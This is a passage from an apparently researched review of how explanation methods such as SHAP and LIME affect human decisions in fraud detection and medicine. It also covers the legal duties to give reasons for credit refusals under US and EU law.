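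With the data alone, the analysts were right 62 percent of the time and took about 60 seconds per payment. With the score, they took 45 seconds but were right only 51 percent of the time, about the same as random guessing, since half the payments in the sample were fraudulent. Adding explanations raised accuracy to between 57 and 60 percent. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level that the researchers used (p = 0.08), and the partial recovery was not significant.

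The analysts liked LIME least, perhaps because its explanations were repetitive. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in 90 percent of its explanations, while TreeSHAP used 89 features and TreeInterpreter used 107. But the analysts agreed with one another most often when they saw LIME's explanations. This comparison of agreement is rough, because only about an eighth of the payments in each sample were reviewed by all three analysts.

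### Real fraud rates, real costs and fake explanations

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) used the same retailer, the same three analysts and the same three explanation methods in a more realistic experiment. It kept the true fraud rate of 15 percent for uncertain payments, and analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each condition had 500 payments, and the analysts answered the same questions about confidence in every condition.

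The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed features picked at random, and the other features that could not matter, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

They replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue, which they call percent dollar regret. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the retailer an estimated three times its value, because it loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. Declining an honest customer costs much less. The researchers assume that half of these customers pay another way, and that one in ten leaves for good and takes away future purchases worth three times the payment. The expected cost is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment. Honest payments are worth four times their value once future purchases count, so:

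regret = (3 × value of frauds approved + 0.8 × value of honest payments declined) / (4 × value of all honest payments)

The table compares the two experiments.

| Analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds | 2022: accuracy | 2022: regret | 2022: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
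| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

This time the score raised accuracy by almost six points and cut the average time by 28 seconds. About 22 of those seconds came from analysts escalating less often, since the researchers counted each escalation as ten extra minutes. Regret hardly changed because the score mostly stopped analysts from declining honest customers, which is the cheaper mistake.

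None of the explanation methods improved on showing the score alone, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The fake explanations did about as well as the real ones.

LIME had the highest accuracy but also the highest regret, although the differences in regret between the explanations and the score alone were not significant. Analysts who saw LIME's explanations approved more payments and caught 39 percent of the frauds, compared with 49 percent for those who saw only the score. When 15 percent of payments are fraudulent, approving every payment would give 85 percent accuracy, higher than any in the table. Regret would then be about 13 percent if fraudulent and honest payments were of similar size.

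### What the change of design changed

Neither experiment showed that explanations make analysts more accurate than the score does. Amarasinghe and colleagues present their result as a reversal of the earlier one, which they say found that explanations significantly raised accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues reported that gain as not significant. The experiments differ on the effect of the score, which hurt accuracy in 2021 and helped it in 2022. One possible reason is the fraud rate, since analysts who are used to seeing few frauds may judge badly when half the payments are fraudulent. But the researchers changed several things at once, and the analysts had already practised on the first experiment, so nobody can say which change mattered most.

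Analysts in the 2022 experiment answered the same questions in every condition, so the researchers could compare confidence with performance, which the 2021 design did not allow. Analysts said they were sure of their decision 12 percent of the time with the data alone, 24 percent with the score, 27 percent with TreeSHAP, 33 percent with TreeInterpreter and 36 percent with LIME. Regret was also highest with LIME. Confidence with the fake explanations was about the same as with the score alone, so the analysts could tell that something was wrong with them, but this made no clear difference to their decisions.

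Interviews suggest how analysts spent the extra seconds. One analyst stopped using explanations that made no sense, while another checked them against the payment record. The analysts wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been for earlier payments and whether it matched their team's usual reasoning.

Five hundred payments per condition give a fair picture of how these three analysts behave, but not of how other analysts would behave. The retailer had no other analysts to recruit. The conditions also ran in a fixed order. The analysts approved 72 percent of payments at the start and 86 percent at the end, when they saw the fake explanations, so some of the differences between conditions may reflect a drift in their habits.

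### Eight versions of the Shapley value

Both experiments explained a random forest and tested only one version of SHAP. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions, which differ only in the value function, the rule for filling in unknown features. They trained a LightGBM model and a logistic regression on each of five datasets, which covered maternal health, German loans, incomes, home-equity loans and real card payments. The 37 participants made 3,735 case reviews.

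Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts, although the paper's abstract mentions only professional analysts. Most of the others had some knowledge of machine learning, and many knew Shapley values. Each participant saw several kinds of explanation in random order, without knowing which was which, and some cases with no explanation. The screen showed the model's score, the four largest feature contributions as bars, a short text such as "Age value of 70 is high", and the case's data. Participants then marked the case as a risk or not, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

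The next table gives two benchmark scores for each version, then its effects on people as odds ratios. For confidence and accuracy, a ratio of 1 means the same odds as with no explanation, and for clarity it means average. A confidence ratio of 1.58 means the odds of a higher rating were 58 percent greater than with no explanation.

| Unknown features take | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
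|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| The average value | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Any value in the range, equally often | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Values from whole rows of data (interventional) | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Values drawn separately from each column | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Values from similar rows (conditional) | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
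| Values from a counterfactual row | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Values from rows with a chosen range of scores | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

No version of the explanations significantly improved accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that explanations have no effect. The best odds ratio for accuracy was 1.19, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. For someone who is right 75 percent of the time without an explanation, this means accuracy with one could be anywhere from 71 to 84 percent. No version reliably sped up reviews, and filling in zeros made a typical review about 16 percent slower.

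All eight confidence figures are above 1, and three are well above it. The paper's claim that explanations "consistently" raised confidence is too strong for the version at 1.02, but the contrast with accuracy is clear. The professional analysts were faster than the other participants on typical cases but no more accurate once the researchers had adjusted for differences between cases.

To make all eight versions equally fast, the researchers trained neural networks to output the Shapley values directly, then compared the outputs with a slow, careful KernelSHAP calculation. The network for the conditional version identified the correct top feature in only 63 percent of cases, and the one for the counterfactual version in 53 percent. These were the two least accurate networks, yet their explanations raised confidence the most. An explanation can evidently reassure people even when it is a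 poor estimate of what it is meant to measure. Because the conditional network was so inaccurate, the experiment provides little evidence about how exact conditional values would have performed.

The eight did not include LightGBM's own SHAP values, which are path-dependent. The closest was probably interventional SHAP, which did not stand out on clarity or confidence.

### Benchmark scores against human judgements

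The table gives little support for the assumption that explanation methods with better deletion and insertion scores are more useful, although developers often use these tests to choose a method. Filling in zeros had the best deletion score, but participants found it the most confusing. Drawing from rows with a chosen range of scores had the best insertion score but the second-worst clarity rating. Participants rated values drawn separately from each column clearest, though this method tied for last on insertion.

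Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then tested, case by case, whether each explanation's benchmark scores predicted how clear people found it and how confident they felt, controlling for case difficulty and participant experience. None of the standard metrics was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although many researchers assume that such explanations are easier to follow.

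The paper concludes that such metrics suit debugging but can't replace tests involving people. The evidence supports this for clarity and confidence. The paper also mentions "decision utility", but this test did not use accuracy or any rating of usefulness as an outcome. Since higher confidence did not bring better decisions, a metric that predicted confidence would not have been a good guide to decision quality.

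Their advice to developers has a similar problem. They recommend three versions for clarity (interventional, column-by-column and conditional), but only the column-by-column version was significantly clearer than average. They also warn against the conditional version because it inflates confidence.

### Anaesthesiologists and a boosted model

The best-known positive result with professionals comes from medicine and involves a gradient-boosted model. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) describes Prescience, a system built from the records of about 53,000 operations at two hospitals. It predicts hypoxaemia, a drop in blood oxygen to 92 percent saturation or lower.

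Prescience shows the patient's odds of hypoxaemia relative to normal and the factors behind them. In one example the odds are 2.4 times normal. High body mass index multiplies them by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and everything else by 1.2. The multipliers combine this way because the contributions add on the log-odds scale.

Five anaesthesiologists watched replays of recorded operations and estimated the risk. On about half of the cases, they also saw Prescience's prediction and explanation. The table gives the AUC for the doctors' estimates and for the model's.

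| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery: hypoxaemia at any point (198 cases) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery: hypoxaemia in the next five minutes (523 cases) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors improved a great deal but still did slightly worse than the model alone. Lundberg and colleagues point out that a doctor who moved away from the model's estimate was more likely to be wrong than right.

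The experiment can't show whether the explanations helped, because no doctor saw the prediction without an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues make this criticism. In their own experiment, all the measurable gains came from the model's score, so the doctors here may simply have copied an accurate prediction.

The cases were also unusual. Hypoxaemia followed in about half of the pre-surgery cases and a third of the moments during surgery. According to the University of Washington (2018), the team deliberately chose moments that would be hard to predict, such as when a patient's oxygen had been steady for ten minutes and then fell. A doctor watching the monitor has little information to predict the fall then, so a model probably helps more than it would on an ordinary day.

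The paper estimates that the system could help US doctors anticipate another 2.4 million episodes a year, assuming they now anticipate 15 percent of episodes. The university's announcement said doctors could "anticipate and prevent" these 2.4 million cases, although no one had tested whether the system helped prevent them. The announcement also said that the system was not ready for operating rooms. Eight years later, Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, found that SHAP had become the dominant explanation method in the field, but that the field still lacked evidence from prospective trials and a standard way to evaluate explanations.

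### What clinicians like and what they do

Most later studies with clinicians collect opinions. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, recruited 39 nurses and physicians, a large sample for this kind of study. Each participant reviewed five patients whom a neural network had flagged as likely to die or need intensive care within a day. For every patient, they saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and an anchor rule. After each explanation, they rated their trust and understanding and could revise their list of the five features that mattered most.

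All three types of explanation raised trust and changed some of the lists, and attributions had the largest effects. Nearly half of the participants wanted to see several types together. But the model had rated all five patients as high risk, and an expert had confirmed that they looked high risk. Nobody saw a wrong prediction, so the study can't show whether an explanation would have helped a nurse catch one.

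Familiarity may explain some of the approval. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), a set of interviews with staff who treat heart disease, one clinician praised a SHAP chart because its top feature was the one they would have guessed, which is a judgement of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Another said they did not know what a SHAP value is. After the interviewers explained the units, most participants found the charts intuitive, though some wanted to see the normal range for each measurement.

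Clinicians' opinions can also differ from their behaviour. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) tracked where physicians looked during simulated cases in which an AI system sometimes recommended unsafe treatment. The physicians looked longer at the unsafe recommendations, so they seem to have noticed something odd, but they did not look any longer at the four explanations beside them. The time they spent looking at an explanation was unrelated to how useful they later said it was.

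### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of this risk because confidence rose while accuracy did not. Their results don't establish automation bias, because the researchers did not report how often people followed a wrong score with and without an explanation. But the concern is reasonable, since an attribution can make a loan officer more confident in a bad refusal as easily as in a good one.

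In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), ten clinicians compared SHAP, a tree-based explanation and a readable model on predictions of whether a COVID-19 patient needed a hospital bed. A thesis by Orlowska, apparently on the same experiment, reports that clinicians followed the advice 86 percent of the time although only half of the predictions were correct. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted about 72 percent of the wrong ones. The experiment seems to have had no comparison with predictions shown without explanations, so the explanations may not have caused this overreliance.

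A larger study in *Nature Medicine* (August 2026) did include that comparison, but with photographs of skin conditions instead of tables. According to Digital Health Insights, primary care physicians and lay people made diagnoses with an AI prediction alone, with a text explanation from a language model, or with pictures of similar cases. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the clinicians did best with the prediction alone. The text explanations raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong, and people often found vague explanations more convincing than specific ones.

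People also relied on the AI system more when they saw an explanation before forming their own view, so the researchers suggest asking users to commit to a first diagnosis before the system shows them anything. A fraud team that did this would lose some of the time that the score saves.

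## Use in practice and legal duties to give reasons

In the best-known study of how organisations use model explanations, from 2020, Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. They found that most deployed explanation methods served machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug models, rather than the people affected by the models' decisions.

*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) gives a similar account. It describes the methods as often designed by and for engineers, who use them to look for problems in a model's data, accuracy, robustness and fairness. It also notes confusion among the data scientists who use the tools. This evidence is several years old, and what people say about their work in interviews may differ from what they do.

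It is also easier to provide adequate explanations to engineers than to applicants. An engineer who doubts an attribution can edit the row and rerun the model, so a misleading explanation may waste an hour. A refused applicant can't run the model and has only the lender's letter.

Lenders use explanations both internally and with customers. Baesens and colleagues report that SHAP has become popular in the credit industry. In the talk *Mathematics of Explainable AI with Applications to Finance*, Miroshnikov (2024), a researcher at the lender Discover, said that lenders can use feature attributions to judge marketing campaigns, describe groups of customers, and find the main factors behind a refusal. Only the last use produces an explanation for the customer, which American lenders must provide by law.

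### The American duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a US lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, or to explain how to get them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. Congress added the requirement in 1976, partly to discourage discrimination and partly to help applicants improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake.

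Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the notice to state the principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so "your score was 1.2 and our limit is 0.5" would not be enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, explains in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

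A notice therefore needs much less detail than an attribution, with no numbers or directions of effect. But it must name only factors the lender actually scored, and it must include every principal reason, even one that might puzzle the applicant, such as "age of automobile".

Conditional Shapley values fit the requirement poorly because they can credit a feature that the model never uses. A lender that listed such a feature in a notice would be giving a reason it had not scored. Path contributions, path-dependent Shapley values and interventional Shapley values avoid this problem.

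### From attributions to reason codes

A reason code is a standard phrase, such as "delinquent credit obligations", that a lender attaches to one or more features. To choose the codes for a refused applicant, the lender can compute an attribution for each feature and discard those that lowered the risk score. It then combines features that share a code, sorts the codes by the size of their attributions and prints the top few. The commentary sets no maximum but states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Miroshnikov notes that a credit card risk model can have 100 features or more, so most will not appear in a given notice.

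Combining features can change how they rank. Suppose missed payments at one credit bureau contribute 0.3, missed payments at a second bureau contribute 0.3, and income contributes 0.4. Income comes first if the lender ranks the three separately, but missed payments come first if the lender adds the two bureaus' contributions together. Miroshnikov recommends grouping dependent features and using a method such as the Owen value, which divides the total contribution among groups before dividing each group's share among its features. This makes explanations more stable and brings conditional and interventional values into agreement. But an applicant can't tell from a combined reason which bureau's file to check for errors.

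The choice of attribution method can also change the order of the features. The table shows four attributions for the refused applicant in the loan example, all for models that agree on every applicant's score.

| Method | Missed payments | Income | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path contributions, tree A as drawn | 0.3 | 0.7 | Income |
| Path contributions, tree A reversed | 0.6 | 0.4 | Missed payments |
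| Shapley values, compared with all applicants | 0.45 | 0.55 | Income |
| Shapley values, compared with accepted applicants nearest the cutoff | 1.0 | 0 | Missed payments |

The first two rows differ only in the order of the splits inside one tree, so two lenders could make the same decision on every applicant and still give this applicant different main reasons.

The last two rows follow from the commentary, which doesn't require any one method of choosing reasons but describes two acceptable ones. The first finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. The second compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Both assume a points table that scores each factor separately. A boosted model has no such scores, so an attribution method has to supply them, with the comparison group as its baseline.

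In the loan example, the accepted applicants nearest the cutoff are the 30 with a low income and no missed payments. The refused applicant differs from them only in having missed payments, so this comparison attributes the refusal entirely to missed payments, although a higher income would have reversed the decision. A lender using this baseline might leave income out of the notice, while one comparing against all applicants would list it first. The two accepted methods can disagree even for a points table, because the two comparison groups have different averages.

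The order of the features hardly matters when there are two, because the lender can list both, but with 100 it determines which four reasons the applicant sees. A lender could then pick the method that gives the most convenient reasons. Fixing the method in advance would prevent that. The lender can also check each reason by changing the feature and rerunning the model. For the refused applicant, changing either feature reverses the refusal, so both reasons pass this check.

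A sufficient reason such as "missed payments and low income" would make a good notice, and it would not require ranking features. But on larger tables, sufficient reasons can have up to 13 conditions, far more than the four described as useful in the commentary.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. A footnote states that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them. The bureau's second circular on complex models, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), states that lenders may not rely on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms when the reasons listed are not the accurate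 ones.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* list still included them in mid-2026. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau's present policy is generally not to issue guidance. The bureau did not dispute the content of any of the documents in its withdrawal notice, and it planned to review whether to reinstate some of them.

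The withdrawal changed less than it may seem, because the duty to give reasons comes from the act and the regulation. The commentary still requires accurate reasons that relate to the factors scored, with no exception for complicated models. Under Regulation B's notes on the sample forms, creditors also may not tick the closest reason on the checklist when it isn't the real one.

Lenders no longer have the bureau's explicit statement that they must validate post-hoc explanations. That statement, made in a footnote, did not quite fit boosted trees because TreeSHAP's values are exact, but lenders still have to justify the value function and the baseline.

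Some states are adding their own duties. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct errors. A bank can show this data without any explanation method, since it only needs the row of inputs. But an applicant who receives 100 values may not know which to check first, and a short list of reasons would help. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* likewise treats refusal notices as part of a wider system that lets consumers contest decisions made on inaccurate data.

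### The FinRegLab and Stanford tests

FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, ran the largest test of explanation tools against these duties with two Stanford professors, Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) lists the seven companies that supplied tools: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers applied these tools and several open-source ones, including SHAP, to a range of underwriting models.

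They judged the tools on fidelity, consistency and usability, according to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a short paper from the project. Usability meant whether a lender could use the output to meet its legal duties. For refusals, that meant producing the required reasons. For fair lending, it included finding a less discriminatory alternative, a different model that would reduce the disparity between groups of applicants.

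FinRegLab (2023) concluded that some explanation tools could reliably identify the features that matter for regulatory purposes, even in complex models, and that researchers can evaluate such tools systematically without knowing the right explanation in advance. This is encouraging for lenders that use boosted trees, but a lender can't assume that the tool it has bought is one of the reliable ones.

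The study also examines the link between a tool and a model. A tool can identify the features that drive the score, but the resulting notice can leave the applicant unsure what to do. Regulation B allows this because it doesn't require a lender to say which changes would be enough for approval.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic involved. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on how this right applies to credit scores in case C-203/22.

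A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the contract would have cost only €10 a month and the customer's credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had explained too little. The court that had to enforce that decision then asked the Court of Justice what the agency must disclose.

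The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can tell which of their data it used. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. A lender therefore could not comply by sending an applicant its LightGBM file or the application's path through 100 trees.

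The court suggested that it might be suitable to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual. For the refused applicant, it could read: "We used your payment record and your income. We would have accepted you with no missed payments, or with an income of at least €25,000." Shapley values don't show which changes would be enough to change the decision.

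A credit agency may not be able to write that sentence, because the phone company or lender often sets the cutoff. The agency can still explain how the score would change if the inputs changed. For a boosted model, this takes only a few reruns or an individual conditional expectation curve for each important feature.

The ruling also requires the agency to explain the score that was used if the company showed the customer a different one. To do this months later, the agency would need the applicant's data as they stood at the time of scoring and the exact version of the model, because a retrained model could give different reasons.

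Dun & Bradstreet had objected that the information was a trade secret. The court ruled that this did not justify a blanket refusal. A company that raises this objection must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR rule concerns solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include assessing creditworthiness. The credit entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so it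 wouldn't cover a payment that a fraud model blocked.

It is not entirely clear when Article 86 applies, but on a plain reading it already does. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendment, lists 11 changes, none of them to Article 86. Under the amended *Article 113*, every part of the act without its own date applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has no date of its own.

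But Article 86 applies only to decisions that involve high-risk systems, and the section that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. A lender could argue that no credit model will legally count as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right to an explanation before then. The text doesn't settle this. Lenders would be safer assuming that the right exists now, especially since the GDPR may already require them to explain fully automated refusals.

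Explanation methods can supply part of what Article 86 requires. Attributions or a sufficient reason can identify the main elements of a model's score, and a counterfactual can show what would have changed it. None of these methods can show what role the score played in the decision. If a loan officer saw an applicant's score, read the file and then refused the loan, only a record of the officer's reasoning would show whether the score determined the refusal.

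American lenders face a similar problem when they combine scoring with human judgement. Under Regulation B's commentary, the reasons for a refusal must come from whichever stage the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey area and an officer then refuses the application, the notice must give reasons from both the model and the officer's assessment.
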